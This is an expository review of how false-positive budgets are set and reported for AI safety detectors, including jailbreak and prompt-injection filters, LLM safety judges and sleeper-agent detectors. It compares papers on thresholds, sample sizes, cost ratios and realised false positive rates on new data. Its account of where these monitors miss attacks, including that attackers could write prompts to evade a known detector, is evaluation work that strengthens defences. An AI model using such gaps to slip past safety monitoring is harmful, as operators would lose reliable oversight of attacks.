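Researchers often set the false positive rate at 1%, and some give no reason for it beyond strictness. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses this strict limit to compare its own detector with others. Two of the others, GradSafe and HiddenDetect, have moderate true positive rates at that limit. Most of the rest catch almost no attacks, which makes them hard to compare with each other. Results at a higher false positive rate would have helped.

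Liu gives two reasons for 1%. A detector that screens every tool output sees far more harmless outputs than attacks, and researchers who study membership inference (determining whether a particular record was in a model's training data) already report results at a low FPR. Both reasons support a low budget, but neither singles out 1%. In the made-up detector's traffic, an FPR of 1% means about 14 false alarms for each attack caught. If attacks were ten times rarer, it would mean about 143.

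Goehausen and Sousa (2026) give a more specific reason in *GATE AI*, a vendor's evaluation of its own detector. They describe 1% as a deployment choice that approximates the rate above which users report alert fatigue and start to ignore or bypass the detector, but they cite no source. Fatigue is also unlikely to begin at any particular FPR, because people react to the number of alarms they see. At an FPR of 1%, a service with 1,000 harmless prompts a day produces 10 false alarms, and one with a million produces 10,000.

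The size of test sets may help explain why a 1% budget is common. Liu's main set from AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents, has 585 harmless outputs. On that set, a 1% budget allows five false alarms and a 0.1% budget allows none. A 1% rate is useful as a common reporting point, but it isn't evidence of the rate a service should accept. Anthropic, for example, set its jailbreak filters to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations.

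### Tied scores and budgets out of reach

Some detectors give many inputs the same score, often because they use a short scale or round their results. Suppose 30 of 1,000 harmless prompts get the top score of 1.000. A 1% budget sets the threshold at the 990th lowest score, which is also 1.000. A detector that flags only scores above the threshold then flags nothing, so its TPR is zero. If it also flags scores equal to the threshold, its FPR is 3%. No threshold gives an FPR between 0 and 3%. Gao flags only scores above the threshold, so ties can push the FPR below the budget but never above it on the threshold-setting data.

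One solution is to select at random among tied inputs, as the Neyman–Pearson lemma allows. Gulati and Wunder do this to fill the last places in a review queue. Random selection works less well for a filter that blocks prompts. If the filter blocked a random third of the prompts with the top score, most attacks with that score would get through on the first attempt, and attackers could resend the rest.

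More decimal places help if rounding caused the ties, but not if the detector ranks harmless inputs above attacks. In one of Liu's examples, PIGuard gave a score of 1.00 to "Password updated.", a harmless message from an agent's tool. Once Liu raised the threshold enough to limit false alarms to 1%, PIGuard missed almost every attack in that benchmark. In *PIDS-Bench*, the detectors scored harmless security text too high to meet a budget of 5%. At thresholds that caught at least half of the attacks, the better detector's FPR on that text never fell below 15.5%.

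Evaluators also need a rule for budgets that a detector can't match exactly. *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (2025), a competition to detect machine-written text, searched for a threshold with an FPR within 0.05 percentage points of 5%. If the search failed after 50 steps, the organizers used the threshold with the closest FPR below 5%. This fallback keeps detectors within the budget, but it could compare one detector at an FPR of 5% with another at 2%. Reporting the FPR next to each TPR would let readers see the difference.

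### How many harmless examples a budget needs

The smallest sample that can support a budget is one in which no harmless input triggers an alarm. If the true FPR were α, the chance of seeing no false alarms among *n* independent harmless inputs would be (1 − α)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the FPR is below α, this chance must be 5% or less:

*n* ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − α)

The result is roughly 3/α.

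| Budget | Harmless examples needed, with no false alarms |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Tong and colleagues derive the same minimum sample size for their method, because even the highest score in a smaller sample is not a safe enough threshold. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) gives a condition of the same form for classifiers that may decline to decide.

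A detector has to have a true FPR well below the budget to have a good chance of passing this test. One with a true FPR of 0.05%, half the 0.1% budget, would get through 2,995 harmless examples without a false alarm only about 22% of the time. A larger sample allows for some false alarms. With 30,000 examples, up to 20 false alarms would still show that the FPR is below 0.1%, and the same detector would pass about 92% of the time.

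Many evaluations use much less data. Tehabsim and colleagues set one group of thresholds on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, so a 1% budget left only two prompts above the threshold. Their study was partly a test of how well such thresholds work, but an operator who wanted 95% confidence that the false positive rate was no more than 1% would need at least 299 prompts.

The examples also have to be independent. Gao counts ten attempts at the same task as one example, because they are likely to get similar scores. In a test with a web-browsing agent, this left 23 harmless examples, but a 10% limit needed 29 and a 5% limit needed 59. Gao's procedure therefore set no threshold and raised no alarms. Gao reports this as an abstention rather than an FPR of zero, which would look like a success.

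A confidence interval shows how precisely an evaluator has measured the FPR. *Constitution-Guided Watermarking* (2026), a study of hidden statistical marks in AI-written text, tests its detectors on 5,000 unmarked texts that it did not use to set the thresholds. The 95% interval for every detector includes the intended FPR. With 5,000 texts, a measured FPR of 1% has a 95% interval from about 0.7% to 1.3%, which rules out a true FPR of 2% but not one of 1.2%.

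If a detector catches 70 of 100 attacks, the 95% interval for its TPR runs from about 60% to 79%, however many harmless prompts the evaluator collects. All these calculations assume that new harmless inputs come from the same population as the sample, which is often untrue.

### The cost ratio behind a budget

*Imbalanced classification* (2020) presents minimizing weighted costs and limiting one error rate as separate approaches. But both produce a threshold, and any sensible threshold implies a range of cost ratios, the values of *r* for which it minimizes weighted costs. *Neyman-Pearson Multi-class Classification via Cost-sensitive Learning* (2021) uses this connection to solve the budget problem with cost-sensitive methods.

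The main objection to budgets is therefore that setting one still involves a judgment about costs, but hides it. The table shows the cost ratios at which each of the made-up detector's three thresholds has the lowest cost, when the options are those thresholds, flagging nothing and flagging everything.

| Choice | Implied *r* at a prevalence of 0.1% | Implied *r* at a prevalence of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
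| Flag nothing | below 2.5 | below 25 |
| FPR 0.1% | 2.5 to 30 | 25 to 300 |
| FPR 1% | 30 to 200 | 300 to 2,000 |
| FPR 5% | 200 to 9,500 | 2,000 to 95,000 |
| Flag everything | above 9,500 | above 95,000 |

If the developer who rejected cost ratios as "false precision" chose the 1% threshold here, they would be acting as if a miss were between 30 and 200 times as bad as a false alarm. This range is wide, but it excludes many views that a reasonable person might hold. It also depends on how common attacks are. If attacks become ten times rarer and an operator keeps the 1% budget, the operator is acting as if each miss had become about ten times as bad, even though the harm from a miss hasn't changed.

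The implied ratio also depends on the detector. Suppose a better detector catches 90%, 96% and 98% of attacks at the three budgets. At a prevalence of 0.1%, its 1% threshold is the best of the three for ratios from about 150 to 2,000. An operator who believes that *r* is 100 should therefore use the 1% budget with the old detector and the 0.1% budget with the new one. With the new detector, a 1% budget would produce errors equivalent to 13,990 false alarms a day, compared with 10,999 at 0.1%. Hand criticized the AUROC for weighting errors differently for different detectors, and a fixed budget has the same flaw when used to choose an operating point.

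The rule also gives no reason to stop before the budget runs out. An operator with a 5% budget would use the made-up detector's loosest threshold even if *r* were 100. Moving there from the middle threshold adds 39,960 false alarms and prevents 200 misses, which at that ratio are only as bad as 20,000 false alarms.

Some false positive budgets reflect a real limit on review capacity, not just an implicit judgment about the costs of errors. If the reviewers can read at most 11,000 flags a day, flags beyond that number do no good, however harmful a miss would be. Over time, though, the operator can hire more reviewers, and deciding how many to hire means weighing their pay against the harm they would prevent.

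### What several anchors can settle

The objection is weaker when the budget is used for reporting. A researcher who publishes the TPR at false positive rates of 0.1%, 1% and 5% lets readers choose a threshold using their own cost ratio and prevalence. Suppose a reader runs a service with 50,000 prompts a day, 1% of them harmful, and thinks a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm. With the made-up detector's rates, a day's errors are as bad as about 15,050 false alarms at the strictest threshold, 7,995 at the middle one and 4,975 at the loosest. The reader should choose the loosest, but with the same cost ratio the middle one would be best if only 0.1% of the prompts were harmful.

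If the researcher had reported only the 1% figure, the reader could have worked out that using the detector was better than flagging nothing, which would cost 25,000, but not that a looser threshold would cut the cost by more than a third. Three anchors serve a much wider range of readers than one, but some readers will still lack the figure they need. Someone with a very high cost ratio may need an FPR above 5%, and someone else's best threshold may lie between two anchors.

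Adding more anchors doesn't show which attacks the detector misses. Suppose 900 of 1,000 attacks ask for spam and 100 ask for help with weapons. One detector catches 690 spam requests and 10 weapons requests, and another catches 600 and 100. Both have a TPR of 70%, but the first misses 90 weapons requests and the second misses none. Tehabsim and colleagues recommend reporting TPR separately for each family of attacks. This would help, although families defined by attack technique can still mix trivial and dangerous requests.

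Results at a few anchors can also hide a change in which of two detectors is better. Tong and colleagues give a simulated example with two classifiers. Given the distributions they used, the ROC curves cross at an FPR of about 16%, where both classifiers catch half of the positive cases. The same classifier is better at anchors of 0.1%, 1% and 5%, so a reader with a budget of 20% who relied on those anchors would pick the wrong one. Curves can also cross between anchors. If one detector catches 70% of positive cases at an FPR of 1% and 85% at 5%, and another catches 65% and 90%, a reader with a 2% budget can't tell which is better without the part of the ROC curve between the two anchors, or the scores themselves.

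## Experiments that compare detectors at fixed budgets and by single-number metrics

When two ROC curves cross, the choice of metric can determine which detector ranks higher. Privacy researchers encountered this problem before safety researchers did, and many of the arguments for reporting TPR at a low FPR come from their work.

### The argument from privacy research

Membership inference attacks are attempts to determine whether a record was in a model's training data. Rezaei and Liu (2020) argued in *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks* that published results on these attacks were often misleading because they left out the false positive rate, which was high. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) then set out how researchers should report such attacks in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*.

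"Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles" compares two hypothetical attacks. One is always right about a known 0.1% of users and guesses at random about everyone else. The other is right 50.05% of the time about any user. Both have an overall accuracy of 50.05%, but only the first is a real threat to privacy.

They found a similar problem in a simple real attack, which guesses that a record was in the training data if the model predicts it unusually well. On equal numbers of members and non-members, the attack was right 60% of the time. But of the 1% of records it most confidently labeled as members, only 48% were members, and at an FPR of 0.1% its TPR was zero. The attack beat chance only because it could recognize records that had not been in the training data.

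Carlini and colleagues also object to the AUROC, because most of the area comes from FPRs too high to be practical. They recommend reporting TPR at a fixed low FPR, such as 0.001% or 0.1%, and plotting the ROC curve on logarithmic scales, where the range from 0.1% to 1% takes up as much space as the range from 10% to 100%.

The argument for judging privacy attacks at a low false positive rate (FPR) only partly applies to safety detectors. A privacy attack that exposes a few people with certainty has succeeded even if it fails on everyone else, whereas a jailbreak filter that catches only 0.1% of attacks is almost useless, however certain it is about them. The reason to want a low FPR in safety is the volume of harmless traffic, so how low it should be depends on the prevalence of attacks and on what happens after a flag.

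The warning about the AUROC applies to detectors of rare misbehaviour. Anthropic's detectors for sleeper agents, models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears, had AUROCs of about 97% to 99%. One detector caught 96.8% of the bad cases at an FPR of 5% and 89.5% at 1%, but only 25.6% at 0.1%.

### Detectors that reason before they answer

In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) tested whether this matters when developers choose between having a language model detector give its verdict immediately and having it write out its reasoning first. The researchers, from Apple and the University of Maryland, compared the two modes on two tasks. In the safety task, the model decides whether a prompt or response is unsafe. In the hallucination task, it decides whether an answer is supported by the documents supplied with the question.

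They used eight general models, including Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and three models built for reasoning. They also used three models fine-tuned as detectors. The safety examples came from nine test sets, including ToxicChat, BeaverTails and XSTest, and the hallucination examples came from six. The safety score was the model's probability of answering "Unsafe" divided by its combined probability of answering "Safe" or "Unsafe". In the reasoning mode, they calculated this score after the model had finished reasoning. They measured accuracy at a threshold of 0.5.

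Each cell in the table gives the result with reasoning, then without.

| Detector and task | Accuracy | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Llama 8B, safety | 80.6% / 76.9% | 0.855 / 0.884 | 13.8% / 40.0% | 46.0% / 62.6% |
| QwQ-32B, safety | 80.6% / 80.4% | 0.858 / 0.872 | 8.1% / 31.7% | 40.2% / 59.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, safety | 81.8% / 80.5% | 0.882 / 0.879 | 24.1% / 36.1% | 57.8% / 62.5% |
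| Lynx-8B, hallucination | 83.0% / 71.9% | 0.876 / 0.843 | 35.4% / 46.5% | 60.5% / 59.0% |
| QwQ-32B, hallucination | 85.8% / 81.4% | 0.921 / 0.889 | 39.2% / 51.8% | 69.1% / 65.6% |
| K2-Think, hallucination | 85.7% / 83.1% | 0.934 / 0.903 | 53.3% / 54.4% | 68.2% / 69.6% |

Reasoning raised accuracy for seven of the nine models tested on safety and nine of the ten tested on hallucination. But at a false positive rate (FPR) of 1%, every model on both tasks had a higher true positive rate (TPR) without reasoning. Without it, the fine-tuned safety detector's TPR was nearly three times as high at an FPR of 1% and more than five times as high at 0.1% (19.8% against 3.7%).

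On the safety task, the AUROC agreed better than accuracy with the results at a 1% FPR. It was higher without reasoning for seven of the nine models and nearly tied for the other two. On hallucination, it was higher with reasoning for seven of the ten models. One of those seven is doubtful, because the published table repeats Lynx-8B's error rates on one test set for the larger Lynx-70B. For an evaluator who needed a low FPR, accuracy would therefore have been misleading on both tasks, and the AUROC mostly on hallucination.

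For hallucination detection, the comparison also depends on which FPR is fixed. At an FPR of 5%, reasoning was ahead for five of the ten models, so for those models the curves cross somewhere between 1% and 5%. The better mode then depends on how bad each kind of error is for the operator. Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers contain hallucinations and a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm. At an FPR of 1%, Lynx-8B's errors are as bad as 654 false alarms with reasoning and 543 without. At 15%, where it catches 77.9% of hallucinations with reasoning and 71.6% without, the totals fall to 342 with reasoning and 404 without. This operator should use reasoning and accept the higher FPR, but would choose the opposite if a report gave results only at 1%.

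### Why accuracy and recall moved in opposite directions

Chegini and colleagues attribute the loss at low FPR to overconfidence. With reasoning, most scores fell below 0.1 or above 0.9, and wrong verdicts often had scores as extreme as those of correct ones. To see how this happened, they stopped the model after each word of its reasoning and read the score. One harmless prompt asked for a 60-second video script about making money with AI tools. The model initially gave the prompt a 9% probability of being unsafe. Its reasoning then turned to speculation about get-rich-quick schemes, and the final probability was 99%.

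The average score also rose steadily across all the harmless inputs that the detectors flagged. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because flagged inputs must finish above 0.5, so some rise is guaranteed when the starting scores are low. The averages also approached certainty, which is stronger evidence.

Recall at a fixed FPR depends only on the order of the scores, so extreme scores reduce it only if they put harmless inputs above harmful ones at the top of the ranking. The score distributions show that this happens with reasoning. More harmless examples have very high scores, so the threshold has to rise to keep the FPR at 1%, and it then excludes many harmful examples too.

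Some of the gain in accuracy may come from where the 0.5 threshold falls. In the published counts for safety, Qwen2.5-14B without reasoning flagged 20.8% of harmless examples and caught 79.9% of harmful ones. With reasoning, it flagged 11.3% and caught 71.7%. Because the test sets contain more harmless examples than harmful ones (8,474 and 5,548), this change raised accuracy from 79.4% to 81.9%. The AUROC barely changed, from 0.885 to 0.886. An operator could probably have gotten much of the improvement by raising the threshold on the version without reasoning.

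A default threshold can produce far more false positives than a strict budget allows. With reasoning, the fine-tuned detector caught 76.9% of harmful examples at its default threshold, but it also flagged 15.3% of harmless ones. When the false positive rate was limited to 1%, it caught only 13.8% of harmful examples.

These results may not carry over fully to deployment, because the researchers set a separate threshold for each test set, using the same examples on which they measured the TPR, whereas an operator usually has one threshold for mixed traffic. Some test sets were also exceptions to the averages. On CovidQA, a set of questions about the pandemic, QwQ-32B caught 70.6% of hallucinations at an FPR of 1% with reasoning and 26.6% without. With reasoning, the model made few false alarms on that set to begin with.

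Averaging the scores from the two modes raised QwQ-32B's TPR on hallucination to 58.0% at a 1% false positive rate. Its accuracy was 86.0%, slightly above the reasoning mode's 85.8%. The results on safety were less consistent, with the average beating the mode without reasoning for three of the five general models not built for reasoning and doing worse for the other two. Averaging also requires running the detector in both modes on every input.

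How the score is obtained can matter more than whether the model reasons. Chegini and colleagues also asked QwQ-32B to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. On XSTest without reasoning, at an FPR of 1%, the true positive rate was zero using the stated number and 94.9% using the probability taken from the model's output. The two scores generally ranked examples in a similar order, but a model that uses only a few round numbers produces many ties. An AUROC computed from either score would not reflect this difference well.

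### The case for balanced accuracy

*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends a single number that gives no special weight to low FPRs. The paper, whose authors are mostly at Meta, is about judges, which are language models or people that label another model's responses. A developer might use a judge to find out which of two chatbots breaks a content policy more often. The judge's labels determine which chatbot looks safer, but they aren't used to block responses.

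Balanced accuracy is the average of the TPR and the share of harmless responses the judge correctly passes:

balanced accuracy = (TPR + 1 − FPR) / 2

It ranks judges in the same order as Youden's J, an index from medical testing:

J = TPR − FPR

A one-point rise in TPR therefore adds exactly as much to J as a one-point fall in FPR. To see why this suits the comparison of chatbots, let x be the true share of responses that break the policy. The share the judge flags is:

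y = TPR × x + FPR × (1 − x)

If a second chatbot's true share is higher by Δx, the first term rises by TPR × Δx and the second falls by FPR × Δx. The measured difference is:

Δy = (TPR − FPR) × Δx = J × Δx

A judge's false positives and false negatives both shrink the measured difference, and J is the fraction of the real difference that remains. If a judge has a J of 0.6, a real difference of 10 percentage points would be measured as 6.

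In one of the paper's examples, one judge catches 76% of violations at an FPR of 15%, and a second, more cautious judge catches 57% at 8%. On 1,000 labelled responses, 83 of them violations, the cautious judge has the higher accuracy (90% against 85%) and the higher F1 score. Collot and colleagues prefer the first judge because its J is higher (0.61 against 0.49). If two chatbots break the policy in 5% and 10% of responses, the first judge would measure a difference of about 3 percentage points, and the cautious judge about 2.5. They object to accuracy and F1 because both change with the share of violations in the labelled set, even if the judge's error rates stay the same.

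The paper also simulates 100,000 choices among three judges. Each judge's TPR and FPR are each drawn at random from 0 to 100%, and the judges rank five models that misbehave in 1% to 50% of responses. Choosing by balanced accuracy found the judge that ranked the models best 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1. This result supports balanced accuracy over those metrics, but the simulation covers a very wide range of judges. About half would flag harmless responses more often than harmful ones, and few resemble detectors with an FPR near 1%.

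J also does not account for random variation. Given enough responses, any judge with a positive J would rank two models correctly, however much it shrank the difference between them. With a limited sample, the reliability of the ranking depends on the size of the measured difference relative to chance variation, which a high FPR increases.

In another of the paper's examples, one judge catches 25% of violations at an FPR of 2.5%, and a more cautious one catches 20% with no false positives. The first has the higher balanced accuracy, 0.61 against 0.60, and Collot and colleagues call it the better judge. Suppose each judge labels 1,000 responses from a model that misbehaves 10% of the time and 1,000 from a model that misbehaves 20% of the time. The first judge would flag about 22.5 more responses from the worse model, with a standard error of 10.5. The cautious judge would flag about 20 more,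 with a standard error of 7.6, so it is more likely to rank the models correctly.

### The cost ratio behind Youden's J

An operator who chooses a blocking threshold by maximizing J implicitly assumes a cost ratio that depends on prevalence. If *r* = (1 − prevalence) / prevalence, the average cost per input is (1 − prevalence) × (FPR + 1 − TPR), which equals (1 − prevalence) × (1 − J), so the threshold with the highest J has the lowest cost. The implied ratio is 1 at a prevalence of 50%, 9 at 10%, 99 at 1%, and 999 at 0.1%. Weighting errors in inverse proportion to class size, a shortcut that Hand criticized, gives the same ratio.

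Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, gives the same result in a different notation. He quotes Youden's claim that the index "assumes false positives to be as undesirable as false negatives", and shows that this holds for individual errors only when half the population has the disease. The index weights the two error rates equally, but at any other prevalence a point of FPR covers a different number of people from a point of TPR. Smits points out that an oncologist using J would value a missed lung cancer differently in men and women simply because the disease is more common in men.

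For the made-up detector, J is 39.9% at the strictest threshold, 69% at the middle one and 85% at the loosest. An operator who maximized J would therefore choose the loosest threshold and accept 49,950 false alarms a day. If a miss were really 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the errors at this threshold would be about 50% worse in total than those at the middle one. If attacks became ten times rarer, J would still be highest at the loosest threshold, but its implied ratio would rise to 9,999.

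*Estimating the optimal threshold for a diagnostic biomarker* describes a generalized version that avoids this by giving the two rates unequal weights, based on prevalence and costs. In the notation used here, choosing the highest value of that index is the same as maximizing:

TPR − FPR × (1 − prevalence) / (prevalence × *r*)

At *r* = 100 and a prevalence of 0.1%, each point of FPR counts as much as 9.99 points of TPR. The made-up detector's three thresholds then score about 39, 60 and 40 points, so the middle one is best, as before. But the operator now has to supply a cost ratio, which J seemed to make unnecessary.

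Smits doesn't reject J in every case. In screening for a rare disease, a high implied ratio can be reasonable because a positive result may only mean a visit to the doctor. The same could be true of a safety detector whose flags only lead to a second check. The ratio was also 999 in the earlier example of a reviewer who costs very little per prompt. A ratio that high would be a poor assumption for a filter that refuses the user outright.

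Nor is J a good guide to how common a rare behaviour is in absolute terms. At its highest-J threshold, the made-up detector flags about 5.1% of prompts, when only 0.1% are harmful. An analyst who knows both error rates can correct the figure by rearranging the equation for y:

x = (y − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This gives 0.1%, but the estimate is sensitive to the assumed FPR. If the FPR were really 5.2% and the analyst assumed 5%, the corrected estimate would be about 0.34%, more than three times the true rate. Comparing two models is safer because the FPR error largely cancels out, provided the judge makes errors at the same rates on both. Collot and colleagues warn that this condition may fail when a judge favours responses from its own family of models.

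*Context‐Specific Montreal Cognitive Assessment Cutoffs for Cognitive Impairment in Parkinson's Disease*, a study of a memory and thinking test, uses another rule for estimating prevalence. The rule sets the cutoff so that the share of people who test positive matches the share who have the condition, which makes misses and false alarms roughly cancel out. For the made-up detector, this would mean about 1,000 flags a day and a threshold slightly above the strictest one in the table. According to the study, neither this rule nor J is meant for clinical screening or diagnosis, where the two errors usually have different consequences.

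### Models that make opposite errors

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) shows how much a single accuracy figure can leave out. The benchmark combines about 200 examples from each of seven public safety datasets. It has nearly equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, so ordinary accuracy and balanced accuracy are almost the same.

| Model | Accuracy | Harmless content flagged | Harmful content missed |
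|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.6% | 84.8% | 7.7% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 67.8% | 9.8% | 54.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 82.7% | 27.2% | 7.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 84.7% | 5.7% | 24.9% |

The accuracy figures for Llama and OLMo show that both are weak, but not that they fail in opposite ways. Llama flagged almost everything, including a sentence by someone who found it freeing to come out to their parents. OLMo passed most harmful content, including a statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools.

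Gemma and GPT-4.1 mini are a harder case because their accuracies differ by only two points. GPT-4.1 mini missed more than three times as much harmful content as Gemma, which raised nearly five times as many false alarms. An operator needs these error rates, not just accuracy, to work out that at a prevalence of 0.1%, GPT-4.1 mini would have the lower total cost unless a miss were more than about 1,230 times as bad as a false alarm.

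Hu also maps which of the six general open models has the lowest cost at prevalences from 1% to 50% and cost ratios of 1, 5 and 10. OLMo has the lowest cost in five of the fifteen combinations, all with a prevalence of 10% or less. But the map leaves out flagging nothing, which would cost less than OLMo in all five. At a prevalence of 1% and a ratio of 10, for example, flagging nothing costs the equivalent of 10 false alarms per 100 inputs, and OLMo costs about 15. When half the content is harmful and a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, Gemma has the lowest cost of the six, but flagging everything would cost slightly less. The map compares the models correctly with each other, but in these six combinations none of them is worth using at its default threshold.

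Those defaults are unstable. In the benchmark, each model answers (A) to flag an item and (B) to pass it. When Hu swapped the letters but kept the content and policy the same, OLMo's FPR on a set of moral judgments rose from 3% to 73%, and its miss rate fell from 80% to 2%. Comparing models at a fixed FPR would remove much of this effect if the swap mainly shifted all the scores in one direction, but not if it also changed their order. Hu released the confidence scores for each item, so other researchers can set a common FPR and test this.

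## Tests of whether a budget holds on new data

Setting every detector's threshold to the same FPR makes the detectors comparable on one set of data, but the same thresholds can produce very different FPRs on other data. Part of the difference is chance, since a threshold set on a few hundred harmless prompts will be slightly too high or too low. The rest arises because the new harmless prompts are of a different kind, and a larger sample of the old kind would not correct for that. Three projects set thresholds on one collection of data, froze them and measured the FPR on another. For some detectors, it was several times the budget.

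### Curated prompts and real users

Tehabsim and colleagues tested four detectors that read a language model's internal signals. MTK and GradSafe compare a prompt with reference examples of harmless and harmful prompts, HiddenDetect looks for signals related to refusal, and the linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity. The baseline, windowed perplexity, reads only the text and gives high scores to improbable wording. The researchers ran all five methods on four open chat models (Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna) against twelve families of jailbreak prompts.

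Each detector had two thresholds, both set for an FPR of 5%. The first was set on 200 harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, and the second on about 1,000 harmless prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of real users' messages to a chatbot. The table shows the share of 500 other harmless ToxicChat prompts that each detector flagged at the Dolly threshold.

| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
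|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

MTK's nominal 5% false positive rate rose to between 11.6% and 27.2% on new data. The operator of the made-up detector, which sees 999,000 harmless prompts a day, would have planned for 49,950 false alarms a day but would get about 272,000 at the highest of these rates.

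Chance explains little of this. Tehabsim and colleagues calculated that if the new prompts resembled the old ones, a threshold set on 200 prompts would have about a 5% chance of producing an FPR above 9%, but sixteen of the twenty results in the table are above 9%. When they set MTK's threshold on a ToxicChat sample as small as the Dolly one, the FPR was lower than with the Dolly threshold, so the kind of prompt mattered more than the number of prompts. The Dolly thresholds also produced FPRs above 5% in 19 of 20 cases on WildChat, and leaving out WildChat prompts with obvious jailbreak wording changed little.

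The way the researchers built two of the detectors is part of the cause. MTK and the linear probe both had other Dolly prompts among their reference examples and gave Dolly prompts lower scores than real users' prompts. A threshold set on prompts similar to the reference examples was therefore too low for less similar prompts. This can't be the whole explanation, because windowed perplexity has no reference examples and still flagged 12% to 17% of the harmless ToxicChat prompts.

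The Dolly threshold, which caused the extra false alarms, also made the detectors look better at catching attacks. On Llama-2, the linear probe caught an average of 95.4% of attacks with the Dolly threshold and 70.5% with the ToxicChat one. On Vicuna, the figures were 76.5% and 40.3%. A paper that used only Dolly could have reported a TPR of 95.4% "at 5% FPR", even though that threshold flagged 19.8% of real users' harmless prompts.

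### After resetting the threshold

With thresholds set on ToxicChat, MTK's realised false positive rate was between 3.2% and 5.4%, close to the budget. But at those thresholds it missed almost all the prompts in some families. On Llama-3, it caught 0.2% of prompts in the SAA family, despite an AUROC of 0.918 for that family.

These two figures are compatible. Suppose every attack in a family scored higher than 92% of harmless prompts and lower than the other 8%. The AUROC would be 0.92, but a threshold that flagged only 5% of harmless prompts would catch none of the attacks. For SAA on Llama-2, MTK caught 11.4% of attacks at an FPR of 5.4% and 100% at 7.6%. Those FPRs correspond to 27 and 38 false alarms among the 500 harmless test prompts. With 27 false alarms, the 95% interval for the FPR is about 3.7% to 7.7%, so a different sample of harmless prompts could easily have moved the threshold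 far enough to change the result completely.

The gaps also differed between models. On Mistral, MTK caught every SAA prompt but only 10.8% of AutoDAN and 12.4% of DrAttack, although its AUROC was above 0.92 for both. When Tehabsim and colleagues redrew only the reference examples, detection of SAA on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100%.

They then tried to close the gap by replacing 200 of MTK's 800 harmful reference prompts with prompts resembling SAA, and reset the threshold each time. On Llama-3, detection of SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, while the average for the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, detection of SAA fell from 43.8% to 32.4%, and the average for the other families fell from 47.2% to 9.5%. A developer who updates a detector in response to a new attack therefore has to measure detection of the old attacks again, even if the FPR is still within budget.

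At a stricter budget of 1%, the highest average TPR among the four internal detectors was 41.6%, from the linear probe on Llama-3. MTK had the highest average AUROC on that model (0.962) but caught 17.4% of attacks. On Llama-2, MTK had an AUROC of 0.935 and caught 12.5% of attacks at this budget. Windowed perplexity caught 17.1%, even though its AUROC of 0.574 was barely better than chance, partly because it caught every SAA prompt on that model.

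These averages count each family equally, although one has 19 prompts and many others have 500. They also aren't a fair ranking of the detectors, because the researchers had to adapt HiddenDetect, and GradSafe on three of the models. The researchers used published attack prompts, and the TPRs could be lower in practice because an attacker who knew about the detector could write prompts to evade it.

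### A budget that held while detection collapsed

The developer who rejected cost-weighted thresholds as "false precision" ran a similar test on three trained prompt-injection detectors, covered in *Threshold policy*, a page from the project's documentation. The developer divided the data in four ways, each time holding some sources back for the final test, and repeated each division with three random seeds, which gave twelve runs per detector. Each run had one threshold for an FPR of at most 1% and another for a TPR of at least 99%, making 72 thresholds in all.

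All 72 met their targets on the validation data that the developer used to set them, which shows only that the targets were achievable. The table gives average results on held-out data for two of the detectors. The first is a language model fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights, and the second is a simple classifier on top of an unchanged model.

| Detector | Target on validation data | Held-out FPR | Held-out TPR | Runs that met the target |
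|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA model | FPR at most 1% | 11.5% | 42.4% | 0 of 12 |
| LoRA model | TPR at least 99% | 41.1% | 72.4% | 0 of 12 |
| Frozen probe | FPR at most 1% | 1.0% | 6.3% | 11 of 12 |
| Frozen probe | TPR at least 99% | 89.1% | 95.7% | 5 of 12 |

The frozen probe would pass any check of its false positive budget, but it missed nearly 94% of the attacks. The LoRA model caught far more, but its false positive rate was more than eleven times the budget. In traffic where 0.1% of prompts are attacks, the frozen probe would raise about 159 false alarms for each attack it caught, and the LoRA model about 271. An operator who thought a miss was 100 times as bad as a false alarm should use neither at these thresholds, but could not have worked that out from the false positive rate alone.

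The project's validation sets were small, with about 250 to 1,300 examples each, so a 1% budget allowed at most 2 false alarms in the smallest and 13 in the largest. The twelve runs also reused four splits of the data, so they are closer to four tests than to twelve. Still, sampling error probably doesn't explain an average false positive rate of 11.5% when no run met the target.

### A large sample from another population

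In the third test, the sample used to set thresholds was so large that chance hardly mattered. Weng, Li and Martin (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, asked seven models that read both images and text to label content as safe or unsafe. The score was the probability the model gave to "unsafe" as its first word. They set thresholds for an FPR of 5% on the training part of UnsafeBench, a set of labelled images with about 4,800 harmless examples. With that many examples, the margin of error on a 5% rate is about 0.6 percentage points.

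On UnsafeBench's own test images, the realised FPR averaged 5.4% to 6.0% over the seven models, depending on how the researchers worded the question or combined the answers to several wordings. On a second dataset, HoliSafe-Bench, the same thresholds gave 16.2% to 17.4%. The task there was somewhat different, because the models had to judge an image together with a user's question.

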